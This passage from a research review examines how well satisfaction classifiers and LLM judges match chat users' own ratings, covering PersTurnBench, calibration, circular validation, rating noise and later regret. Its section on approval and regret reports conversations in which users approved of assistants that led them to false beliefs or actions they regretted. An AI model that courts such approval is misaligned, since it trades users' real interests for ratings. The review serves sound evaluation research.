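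The noise in one person's ratings can be large. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 1,500 people in 75 countries rated language models' answers for the PRISM dataset by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying scores from 1 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the cases don't show how common such gaps are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) found that scores of identical answers varied more between people than within one person, which suggests that noise doesn't fully explain the differences between people's ratings.

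An annotator reading a log usually cannot tell what the user's rating habits are. This may be one reason why, in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with users' ratings.

Hashemi and colleagues provide a rough comparison of preferences and rating habits. Using annotators' own answers to the eight detailed questions, their network reached a correlation of 0.72 with separate weights for each person and 0.58 with the same weights for everyone. Converting the shared-weight predictions to each person's scale, without changing their order, raised the correlation to 0.65. Rating habits therefore account for about half of the difference. Only 13 people took part, and the comparison probably understates how much preferences matter, because the answers to the eight questions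 already reflected many of them.

Users also differ in how they behave when satisfied. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found this in search logs, where models for individuals or groups of similar searchers predicted satisfaction better than one model for everyone.

### The conversations behind PersTurnBench

Wang and colleagues built an evaluator that predicts a person's ratings from their past ones, then used it in a benchmark called PersTurnBench. They tested the evaluator on the 6,474 rated answers from planning conversations mentioned earlier. The ratings came from 90 native Chinese speakers, disproportionately students.

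*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes how these conversations were collected. Participants filled in a profile and received a task at random, which they could exchange if it was unrealistic for them. The assistant was also chosen at random from a GPT model, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3, and participants didn't know which one it was.

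After each conversation, participants used a questionnaire to score every answer and chose a reason for any score of 3 or below. The questionnaire described a 3 as neutral, for an answer that gave some inspiration but too little detail, so many of the answers that Wang and colleagues count as DSAT were mediocre rather than bad. The average rating in the full collection was 4.23, and 15.6% of answers were DSAT.

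The evaluator scores each answer without seeing the user's later replies, whereas participants rated every answer, including the first, after the conversation had ended. If an itinerary looked fine until the user noticed two turns later that it ignored the budget, the user's rating may reflect that discovery, which the evaluator has to predict.

### Memory and calibration

To score answers about trips for a user, the evaluator can use that user's past ratings of answers about recipes, gifts and learning, but none about trips. This gives it an average of about 54 ratings per user. A user who clicked thumbs as often as Google's developers did would need about 9,000 turns to provide that many.

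A language model, Qwen3-8B, first condenses these ratings into a memory. It groups the answers the user has rated by score and compares neighbouring groups. Comparing the 3s with the 4s should show what an answer needs to satisfy this user, and the 4s with the 5s what makes an answer excellent. For one user, a plan might need prices to get a 4 and a backup for rainy days to get a 5. The memory also contains the user's preferred format, particular requirements, average score, and a description of the user as strict or lenient, so it mixes preferences with rating habits.

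The same model then rates a new answer by checking whether it meets the user's threshold for a 4 and, if so, the threshold for a 5. An answer that falls short of a 4 gets a 1, 2 or 3, depending on how serious its faults are.

Calibration then adjusts these raw scores to the user's scale. Wang and colleagues tried two methods, which they apply separately to each user's answers in one kind of task. Mean-shift calibration moves all the scores by the same amount:

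$$\tilde{y} = \operatorname{clip}_{1,5}\big(R(\hat{y} + \mu_{\text{past}} - \bar{\hat{y}})\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the raw score, $\bar{\hat{y}}$ is the average raw score in the group, and $\mu_{\text{past}}$ is the user's average past rating. $R$ rounds to a whole number, and clip keeps the result between 1 and 5.

CDF calibration keeps only the order of the raw scores and replaces them with scores from the user's past distribution:

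$$\tilde{y} = F^{-1}\left(\frac{\operatorname{rank}(\hat{y}) + 0.5}{n}\right).$$

The lowest of the $n$ raw scores has rank 0, and $F^{-1}(x)$ is the lowest rating such that at least a fraction $x$ of the user's past ratings are at or below it.

Suppose the raw scores are 3, 4 and 5, and the user's past ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A quarter of the past ratings are 2 or lower and three quarters are 3 or lower, which gives:

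| Raw score | Rank | (Rank + 0.5) / 3 | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.83 | 4 |

The middle answer changes from SAT to DSAT because this user rarely gives a 4. Mean-shift calibration gives the same result here, since the past average is 3 and the raw average is 4. But for a user whose past ratings are 2, 5, 5 and 5, mean-shift calibration leaves the scores at 3, 4 and 5, while CDF calibration changes them to 2, 5 and 5.

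Adding a constant to a language model's scores is often not enough to match them to human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, language models scored the weakest fifth of one set of essays an average of 62 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Raising all the scores to correct the second error would make the first worse. A model's strictness can also depend on the question. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested nine models on ten questions about hate speech and found that a model's strictness on a question differed significantly from its general strictness in 30 of the 90 model-question pairs.

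Both calibration methods assume that the user is about as satisfied as before. If the assistant had improved so much that this user would now rate all three answers 5, the calibrated scores would still be 2, 3 and 4. CDF calibration also produces ties, which are unavoidable with about 18 answers and only five possible scores. The published formula doesn't specify how to rank them.

### Results

The main test used CDF calibration. The table compares the evaluator with methods that use less information about the user. All of these methods except nearest-history and BERT are built on Qwen3-8B.

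| Method | Uses the user's past ratings | Pearson correlation | DSAT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory evaluator | Yes | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Nearest-history | Yes | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge shown similar past answers and ratings | Yes | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Generic judge, Prometheus-style rubric | No | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Generic judge with examples | No | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| SPUR-style rubric | No | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| BERT, trained on ratings | No | 0.01 | 0.23 |

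The memory evaluator has the best results, but its correlation of 0.36 corresponds to only 13% of the variance in ratings. A program that flagged every answer as DSAT would have an F1 of 0.27 if DSAT answers are as common in the test set as in the full collection. Among the generic methods, only the SPUR-style rubric has a higher F1. Its correlation is at a disadvantage because it outputs only SAT or DSAT, which Wang and colleagues convert to 4 and 3.

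They also varied parts of the evaluator on a subset of 20 users with 1,594 rated answers.

| Language model | Memory | Calibration | Pearson correlation | DSAT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | None | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | None | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Mean-shift | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | CDF | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | CDF | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Memory makes the largest difference. Calibration adds a small further improvement because it shifts each user's scores by a different amount. Shifting every score by the same amount would not change the correlation.

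The results were less clear on URS, a dataset in which users rated whole sessions. Adding memory to a calibrated prompt raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.24. But a direct prompt with neither memory nor calibration had a DSAT F1 of 0.52, higher than the 0.46 for memory with calibration.

### How much of the gain comes from rating habits

Nearest-history finds similar moments in the user's other conversations and reuses the ratings the user gave then, without evaluating the new answer. For an answer about a trip, it might return the user's rating of an answer about a birthday dinner. Its correlation is still 0.33, close to the memory evaluator's 0.36.

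The comparison matters especially because of CDF calibration. If the evaluator ranked a user's answers at random, calibration would still give them scores from that user's past distribution. Lenient users' answers would get high scores and strict users' answers low ones, so the scores would correlate with the real ratings even though the evaluator had not judged the answers. Nearest-history gives a rough idea of how high that correlation could be, though it may also benefit from the similarity of the past moments.

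An even simpler method is to predict the user's average past rating every time. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) includes this baseline in its tests on films and books. If any two ratings by the same user have a correlation of $\rho$ across the whole dataset, the average of $n$ past ratings correlates with a new one at

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}.$$

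If the correlation between two ratings by the same user is $\rho = 0.33$, the average of 54 past ratings would have a correlation of 0.56 with the user's next rating. The true $\rho$ could be much lower, because nearest-history's 0.33 may come partly from similarity or from averaging several ratings. But even with $\rho = 0.15$, the user's average would reach 0.37, as good as the memory evaluator. Wang and colleagues describe a similar baseline in their appendix but don't publish its result.

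They also define a measure that would settle much of the question, but they don't publish results for it either. The measure subtracts each user's average from both the real and the predicted ratings before comparing them. A method that predicted only how strictly each user rates would then show no correlation, while one that predicted which answers a user liked less would still show one.

Two other results suggest that the evaluator does learn something from the answers. Its DSAT F1 is 0.37, against 0.24 for nearest-history, and replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 with the same calibration. Apart from ties, CDF calibration gives each user the same set of scores whichever model is the judge, so the higher correlation must come from ranking that user's answers better. Neither result shows how much of the ranking depends on personal preferences, because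 GPT-5.4-mini may be better at recognising answers that most people would dislike.

The evaluator's explanations suggest that it does not reliably identify users' preferences. It too often cites insufficient detail as the reason for a low score. When one user wanted help with an anniversary gift, the evaluator marked the answer down for not meeting requirements about travel and language learning from the user's other conversations.

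Knowing a user's rating habits helps a developer predict the rating that user will give, but it doesn't help find the answers in that user's log that need fixing, because the habits apply equally to every answer.

### Testing new models on old conversations

PersTurnBench uses the Qwen3-8B evaluator to score the answers that different models write at the 300 recorded moments mentioned earlier. It calibrates each new answer's score against the evaluator's scores for the original answers rather than for the other new answers, so that a better model can get better scores.

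| Model | Predicted satisfaction, averaged over users | Answers predicted to be DSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.81 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.69 | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.43 | 13.7% |

No user rated these answers, and Wang and colleagues checked the evaluator only on answers that users had received, mostly from older models. They describe the benchmark as a way to screen models before a user study. The large gap between Kimi and MiniMax is a reasonable basis for choosing which to test first, but the predicted DSAT rates are much less certain because the evaluator often misses answers that dissatisfy users.

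The researchers also tested whether three models would do better with excerpts from the user's earlier conversations. Predicted satisfaction fell slightly for all three. The excerpts didn't include the user's ratings, so they didn't show directly which of the earlier answers the user had liked.

All of these results come from Chinese planning tasks, and most depend on a small language model. A memory can also go out of date. Koren found that film viewers' rating scales changed over the years and that a viewer's ratings on a single day tended to cluster around one value. If an evaluator learned a user's scale from a few sessions when the user was in a bad mood, it could treat the user as a strict rater and keep scoring their later conversations too low.

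## Agreement with what users report, at once and later

Good satisfaction classifiers come close to reproducing labels supplied by third parties, but they agree much less with users' own judgments of their conversations with a chat assistant. In two of the tests below, that correlation was about 0.35.

| Study | Criterion | Input | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (SPUR) | Users' thumbs | Reply-aware | 400 conversations | 77% accuracy |
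| Gooding and Grefenstette (LLM judge) | Users' ratings of conversations | Reply-aware | 5,423 pairs | 70% of pairs in the right order |
| Bodigutla and colleagues | Users' ratings of Alexa sessions | Reply-aware | About 104 sessions | 79% accuracy |
| Hashemi and colleagues (LLM-Rubric) | Paid testers' ratings of their own conversations | Reply-aware | 223 conversations | Correlation 0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | Users' ratings of single answers | Reply-blind | 6,474 answers | Correlation 0.36 |
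| Saito and colleagues | Users' reports of dissatisfaction | Both | 824 messages | Area under precision–recall curve 32% reply-blind, 33% reply-aware (chance 18%) |
| Ultes and colleagues | Callers' ratings during bus enquiries | The call so far | 2,897 exchanges | Rank correlation 0.59 when trained on experts' ratings |
| Sun and colleagues (BoRP) | Experts' scores | Reply-aware | 700 sessions | Correlation 0.81 |
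| Hernandez Caralt and colleagues (GPT-4o) | Experts' frustration labels | Reply-aware | 555 conversations | F1 83% |
| *WildFeedback* (GPT-4o) | Experts' labels of users' messages | Reply-aware | Over 500 messages | Kappa 0.50 for DSAT, 0.69 for SAT |
| *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (PRAISE) | Annotators' labels, SGD | Reply-aware | About 900 messages | Macro-F1 63% |

### Why the figures differ so much

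BoRP's 0.81 and the 0.36 that Wang and colleagues report come from different tasks, so they don't show that BoRP is more than twice as good. BoRP's task was to reproduce the verdicts of experts who used the same rubric, on whole sessions that included most of the user's reactions. The memory evaluator had to predict one person's opinion of one answer before that person had replied.

Changing only whose ratings a classifier is tested against can change agreement a lot. On the bus calls, the classifier trained on experts' ratings agreed much better with the experts (0.79) than with the callers (0.59). Seeing the user's reply may matter less in ordinary chat, where it barely helped Saito and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

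The units also differ. If scores and ratings both follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, the classifier puts a random pair of conversations in the right order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.36 therefore means getting 62% of pairs right, compared with 50% by guessing. The 70% that Gooding and Grefenstette's judge achieved would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59. This probably overstates the judge's performance, because the researchers used only pairs with different ratings, which excludes many of the closest comparisons.

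Accuracy on thumb clicks can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose that a classifier's score has a correlation of 0.4 with satisfaction across all users. It would correctly classify 63% of them as more or less satisfied than average. If only the happiest tenth and the unhappiest tenth of users clicked a thumb, the same classifier's accuracy on those users would be 77%, because none of them would have a lukewarm opinion. SPUR's accuracy on Copilot was also 77%, which is compatible with a fairly weak relationship across all users. The true relationship could be stronger, since nobody has measured how extreme the opinions of Copilot's clickers were.

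### The satisfaction classifier in *How People Use ChatGPT*

The largest published use of a satisfaction classifier is in OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sampled one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and language models then labelled the messages by topic, purpose and apparent satisfaction, without any researcher reading them.

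For the satisfaction label, which the paper calls Interaction Quality, GPT-5 receives the chosen message, up to ten messages before it and the two after it. Those two would normally be ChatGPT's answer and the user's next message. GPT-5 returns Good, Bad or Unknown based on whether the user's next message expresses satisfaction or dissatisfaction. OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't rerun the classifier on other conversations.

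Bad verdicts fell from about 25% of all Good and Bad verdicts in late 2024 to below 20% by the middle of 2025.

The ratio also varied widely by topic. It was above 7 for self-expression (small talk, personal reflection and role play), but 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. People may be happier with ChatGPT for conversation than for programming. But they also write warmly in small talk whether or not the last answer was good, while someone fixing code is more likely to report that it's still broken than to offer praise.

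Chatterji and colleagues tested the classifier in two ways and got quite different results. In one test, three in-house annotators labelled 149 messages from WildChat. The table compares Cohen's kappa for this task and for the paper's other labels.

| Label | Between annotators | Model and annotators' most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
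| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The models agreed well with people on whether a message was about work, but barely agreed with them on whether the user was satisfied. Agreement on satisfaction was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.27 because there were so few messages. The annotators also barely agreed with each other on satisfaction. They had less information than GPT-5, since they saw a one-sentence summary of the earlier conversation and the user's next message, but not ChatGPT's answer. A reply such as "what about Tuesday?" is hard to interpret without knowing what ChatGPT had proposed.

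The other test compared the verdicts with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The researchers took a sample of conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept about 60,000 cases in which the user had clicked a thumb and then written another message. Thumbs-up made up 86% of the clicks. A Good verdict was 9.5 times as likely as a Bad one after a thumbs-up, but only about as likely as a Bad one after a thumbs-down.

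If Unknown verdicts were equally common after both kinds of click, we can use these figures to estimate the breakdown of every 100 clicks that received a Good or Bad verdict.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up (86) | 78 | 8 |
| Thumbs-down (14) | 7 | 7 |

On this reconstruction, the classifier identifies half of the dissatisfied users, and more than half of its Bad verdicts are for people who clicked thumbs-up. Its verdicts match users' ratings 85% of the time, slightly less often than if it always answered Good. The verdicts still contain information, since kappa would be about 0.39, well above the annotators' figure, and the number of Bad verdicts (15) is close to the number of thumbs-down (14).

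The catch rate may be even lower. According to the paper, Unknown verdicts divide roughly evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If this means the number of clicks was roughly equal, users who clicked thumbs-down were about six times as likely to get an Unknown verdict, since there were about one-sixth as many of them. The classifier would then detect fewer than half of the users who clicked thumbs-down.

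The test also leaves out users who didn't click or who left after the answer. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that this sample may not represent all conversations. People who click and then keep writing may well express their opinions more openly than other users, in which case the classifier would do worse on other conversations.

The rising ratio therefore suggests that ChatGPT's users became more satisfied, though a change in what they used it for could also have contributed to the rise. Requests for information or advice, which were rated higher than requests to produce something, grew to 52% of messages over the year. The share of technical help, a low-rated topic, fell from 12% to about 5%, but growth in media, the lowest-rated topic, from 2% to just over 7% would largely have offset this.

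### Circular validation

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* reports a much higher figure than any of these. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored answers from 1 to 5 in 378 coding conversations, and human reviewers agreed with its scores in over 87% of cases. The reviewers, who checked a fifth of the data, were software researchers and graduate students who had not taken part in the conversations.

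The reviewers noticed that "don't", "no" and "not" often went with dissatisfaction, and thanks with satisfaction. The paper doesn't establish that DeepSeek relied on the same words, since the model's instructions came from a standard for answer quality. But the model and the reviewers both worked from the transcript, so neither could detect disappointment that the user didn't express.

Validation is circular when the labels used to test a classifier depend on the same evidence as the classifier. Suppose 30 of 100 users are dissatisfied, and 15 of those 30 complain. If a reviewer and a classifier both look for complaints, they will both label those 15 conversations DSAT and the other 85 SAT. They agree on all 100 conversations but miss half of the dissatisfied users. Asking the users whether they were satisfied would reveal the problem.

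Circularity can also affect the findings researchers draw from the scores. The coding study reports that satisfaction falls as conversations get longer, with more of the later turns spent fixing bugs. A judge of answer quality would give lower scores to conversations full of bugs even if the user had enjoyed solving a hard problem. The decline is plausible, and Gooding and Grefenstette found a similar one in users' own ratings, but the coding study isn't independent evidence for it.

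The same paper also tested satisfaction scores for whole conversations. Because the logs contained no overall ratings from users, student annotators scored 112 conversations, with agreement above 70%. The researchers compared these scores with those from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and SPUR. The prompted language models tended to overestimate satisfaction, and SPUR's scores were also biased on these conversations. The students are no more authoritative about users' feelings than the first reviewers were, but these overestimates are a reason not to generalise from the 87%, which concerned single answers.

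A test of a classifier can be more or less circular. Users give thumb ratings themselves, so testing against those ratings can expose errors that someone reading the transcript would never notice. But if the only ratings in the test come from users who also type their complaints, a classifier can again score well by detecting complaints.

### Noise in users' ratings

Users' ratings are the best available criterion for satisfaction at the time, but even a perfect classifier couldn't predict the noise in them.

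The reliability of a rating, $R$, is the share of its variance that isn't noise. If a person could rate the same answer twice without remembering the first rating, the two sets of ratings would have a correlation of $R$. When the noise is unrelated to the classifier's score,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the score and the user's noise-free satisfaction. With a true correlation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.6,

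$$r_{\text{observed}} = 0.7 \times \sqrt{0.6} = 0.54.$$

Psychologists call this loss attenuation. Even a perfect classifier would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$, so it is unrealistic to expect a correlation close to 1 from any model.

Correcting for attenuation raises the correlations for chat assistants somewhat, but not enough to make them strong. If reliability were 0.6, the memory evaluator's correlation of 0.36 would imply a true correlation of 0.46. For the true correlation to be 0.7, reliability would have to be 0.26, so people's ratings of the same answer would be only weakly correlated from one occasion to the next. The reliability of satisfaction ratings for chat assistants is uncertain, and the repeated ratings from PRISM don't provide an average.

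The correction, dividing by $\sqrt{R}$, can also exaggerate how well the classifier tracks satisfaction. Some people click thumbs-up out of politeness and thank the assistant for the same reason. If the classifier counts thanks as a sign of satisfaction, its errors will be correlated with errors in the ratings, which raises the observed correlation.

Noisy labels also lower the ChatGPT classifier's kappa, but they can explain only part of the low figure. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier because they think its kappa mainly reflects how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.20. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and the annotators agree only to the extent that they recognise the truth, a perfect classifier could still reach about $\sqrt{0.20} = 0.45$ with any one of them. GPT-5 reached 0.14 with their most common label,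 which should be easier to match. Either GPT-5 made many mistakes of its own, or the annotators shared misreadings that it avoided because it could see the answer. GPT-5's better result with thumbs suggests that shared misreadings account for some of the gap.

### Later reports

A user can be satisfied with the March formula on Monday and discover on Friday that it left out the last day of the month. None of the studies in the table compares users' ratings at the time of the conversation with their ratings days or weeks later, so they can't show whether a high score predicts lasting satisfaction.

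Participants in Kim and colleagues' study judged answers from their ChatGPT histories after the fact, with the transcripts in front of them. They hadn't rated the answers when they received them, so there is no way to tell which ones they liked at first.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, comes closer to the right design, although it measures emotional well-being instead of satisfaction. The researchers built 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to detect one emotional cue, such as signs of loneliness in the conversation or the assistant calling the user "honey" or "sweetie".

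The researchers also invited users of ChatGPT's voice mode to fill in a short survey, and could link the answers to the classifiers' results for about 400 respondents who mostly spoke English with ChatGPT. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that triggered the classifiers for affection and for seeking support. This is some evidence that classifiers can detect what users say about themselves elsewhere. However, it compares group averages, so it doesn't show how accurately one could predict a single person's answer. The survey also asked about ChatGPT in general, not about any one conversation.

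The second part of the study was a 28-day randomised trial. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or with one of two voice personalities, and the researchers assigned some participants personal or practical topics. Participants reported their mood after each daily session, answered further questions weekly and completed a final questionnaire. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. They produced 31,857 conversations, which contained more than 300,000 messages according to the trial's main report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

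On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but socialised less. The 10% who spent the most time with ChatGPT reported greater emotional dependence and less contact with other people. A developer who treated long, affectionate conversations as successes would have counted many of this group's conversations as successes. The trial doesn't show that long use caused the later problems. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but not the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so people who were becoming dependent may have chosen to use it more.

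The trial collected conversations, same-day reports and reports from weeks later, all from the same people. It could have directly tested whether a classifier's estimates match users' later reports of satisfaction if it had added a daily question about satisfaction and a follow-up about the same conversation. The high dropout rate would still have been a problem, since people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to quit.

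Using this method to estimate satisfaction would also require care in combining results across messages. In the trial, a conversation counted as positive if a classifier flagged any of its messages. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per message, about 10% of five-message conversations would be wrongly counted as positive, compared with 64% of 50-message conversations. Heavy users could then appear more emotional, or more dissatisfied, because their conversations are longer. Phang and colleagues note this bias and include an analysis that adjusts for it.

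### Approval and regret

Sharma's study of disempowerment provides the most striking evidence that user approval doesn't always mean a good outcome. In more than 500,000 interactions with thumbs feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, approval was higher for conversations with disempowerment potential, whether the potential was for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The pattern changes for conversations in which there were signs that the distortion had actually happened.

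| Signs in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a judgment at odds with their own values | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The difference probably depends on what users had noticed. Most users who had adopted a conspiracy theory or another false belief still held it, so they had no reason to withdraw their approval. People who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude sometimes came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". By then they knew the result, and the thumbs ratings on these conversations were more often negative.

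The regret and the rating come from the same conversation, and thumbs ratings were already low in conversations with regret, so the results don't show that users approved at the time and regretted it later. The study doesn't follow users across conversations or ask them again. If a user clicked thumbs-up, sent the message and lost a friend over it, the study would count them only as satisfied unless they returned to the same conversation to complain.

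The study gives a reason to expect later ratings to differ from immediate ones, at least for advice that people act on. It is less relevant to requests for a synonym or the name of a capital city, because users rarely learn anything afterwards that would change their opinion of the answer.

### How memory changes a rating

Later ratings can differ from immediate ones even if the user has learned nothing new. According to psychology's peak–end rule, people looking back on an experience give much more weight to how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end than to the rest, and little weight to how long it lasted.

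Suppose that two users rate each of five answers as they receive it.

| User | Ratings during the conversation | Average | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.6 | 2 |

User B's conversation was better on average, but user A may remember theirs more fondly because it ended with a success. A classifier that averages its turn scores would rank B higher, while one that emphasises the ending would rank A higher. The first could match what users report immediately but not what they report later, and the second could do the opposite.

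Some labels give extra weight to how a conversation ends. The students who scored whole conversations in the coding study did this deliberately, based on psychological research on recency, and BoRP's rubric also rewards a good ending. A classifier that reproduces such labels learns that weighting from them, so it can't provide evidence that users of chat assistants give endings extra weight when they remember conversations.

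A user's later rating may differ from their first for at least three reasons: they have learned how the answer worked out, they have forgotten most of the conversation, or they are in a different mood. Only the first is clearly a reason to think the original rating was too high or too low as a measure of how much the assistant helped. A rating from a month later isn't automatically more accurate than an immediate one, because the user knows more about the outcome but remembers less of the experience.

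### A test of later validity

A company with access to logs and permission to contact its users could test whether scores predict later reports in the following way:

1. Sample conversations at random, one per user, whether or not the user clicked a thumb. Include extra conversations about spreadsheets, travel plans and personal messages, where problems may appear later, and correct for this in the overall results.
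2. Score every conversation with a classifier that is fixed in advance, once with the user's replies and once without them.
3. Ask a random half of the users for a rating straight after the conversation.
4. Ask everyone how satisfied they are with the same conversation after a day, a week or a month, with the delay chosen at random. Also ask whether they used the answer and whether they have since learned anything that changed their opinion.
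5. Show half of the users the transcript at this point and remind the others only of the date and topic.
6. Have some users repeat their rating shortly afterwards, both at the start and at the follow-up, to estimate how noisy each rating is.

People like to be consistent, so someone who gave a 5 on Monday may repeat it a week later for that reason alone. Only half of the users are therefore asked at the start. If the later ratings of the two halves differ, the first question has influenced the later answers. The transcript comparison helps distinguish forgetting from a real change of opinion.

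A classifier's scores can correlate less with later ratings than with immediate ones even if it predicts satisfaction equally well at both times. Suppose its true correlation with satisfaction is 0.5 both times, but the reliability of users' ratings falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as their memories fade. The observed correlation would drop from 0.39 to 0.32. Researchers could correct for this by collecting repeated ratings to estimate reliability, though users may remember their first answer, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

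For users who gave both ratings, the researchers could also fit

$$L_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I_i + \beta_2 S_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $L_i$ is user $i$'s later rating, $I_i$ the immediate one and $S_i$ the classifier's score. A positive $\beta_2$ would mean that the score helps to predict the later rating even when the immediate rating is known. This could happen if the classifier noticed an error that the user had missed. It could also happen merely because $I_i$ is noisy and the score supplies a second measurement of how the user felt at the time, so the analysis has to allow for that noise.

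With 2,000 users who answer both times, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.04. If only a quarter of those invited answer both times, the company would have to invite 8,000 people. It would also have logs for the other 6,000, so it could at least check whether the classifier scored their conversations differently. If their scores were lower, the ratings would probably overstate users' satisfaction.

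The most informative comparison would be between users who learned something new and those who didn't. If the score predicted later ratings well for users who learned nothing new but poorly for those who did, the classifier would be measuring how good an answer looked before anyone had used it.

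## Estimating satisfaction rates and comparing system versions

A classifier whose scores have a correlation of only about 0.35 with users' ratings is too inaccurate to identify which users were unhappy. But developers often only want to know how many were unhappy, or whether a new version has reduced that number. False alarms and misses partly cancel out in these totals. If one kind of error is much more common than the other, the total will still be wrong, and scoring more conversations won't correct it.

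Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity (DSAT recall) of 0.70 and a specificity, the share of satisfied users it correctly leaves unflagged, of 0.90. If 20 of every 100 users are dissatisfied, it flags 14 of them and 8 of the 80 satisfied users. The observed DSAT rate is then 22%, and more than a third of the flags are wrong. If a new version cuts the true rate to 10%, the classifier flags 7 dissatisfied users and 9 satisfied ones, so the observed rate falls to 16%. With 10,000 conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference is about one percentage point. The improvement is clearly detectable, but it appears as 6 points instead of 10.

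### Correcting an observed rate

If $\pi$ is the true DSAT rate, the observed rate is

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it changes an observed 22% to 0.12/0.60, or 20%, and an observed 16% to 0.06/0.60, or 10%.

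Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that without the correction, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. For this classifier the threshold is a 25% dissatisfaction rate, so the uncorrected estimate would make a good product look worse than it is and a bad one look better.

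The correction fails if the error rates change. Suppose a new version still leaves 20% of users dissatisfied but makes them write less, so fewer complaints appear in the log and sensitivity drops to 0.50.

| Version | True DSAT rate | Sensitivity | Observed rate | Corrected using 0.70 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 0.70 | 22% | 20% |
| New, with fewer unhappy users | 10% | 0.70 | 16% | 10% |
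| New, with terser users | 20% | 0.50 | 18% | 13% |

The observed rate falls from 22% to 18% even though users are no happier, and the outdated correction inflates this false improvement from 4 points to almost 7. The same error could in principle explain part of the improvement that OpenAI's classifier found in ChatGPT.

A negative corrected rate means that false alarms have become rarer than the assumed 10% or that the sample is too small. For example, an observed rate of 8% would produce a corrected rate of −3%. An observed rate of zero is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines agents that handle transactions. Its LLM judge had a recall of about 0.2 for patterns of faults and reported no faults in one batch. The paper argues that this result cannot limit the true rate without human labels, but it can if the sensitivity is known. With a sensitivity of 0.20 and no false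 alarms, zero flags in 1,000 conversations would put the true rate below about 1.5%. However, the paper's 0.2 is a recall for patterns of faults, and the formula needs the sensitivity for individual turns, which could be much lower for some faults.

### When ratings alone are more precise

A developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from conversations that users have rated, and this adds uncertainty. With $n$ scored conversations, and ratings from $m_1$ dissatisfied and $m_0$ satisfied users, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

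$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Scoring more logs shrinks only the first term.

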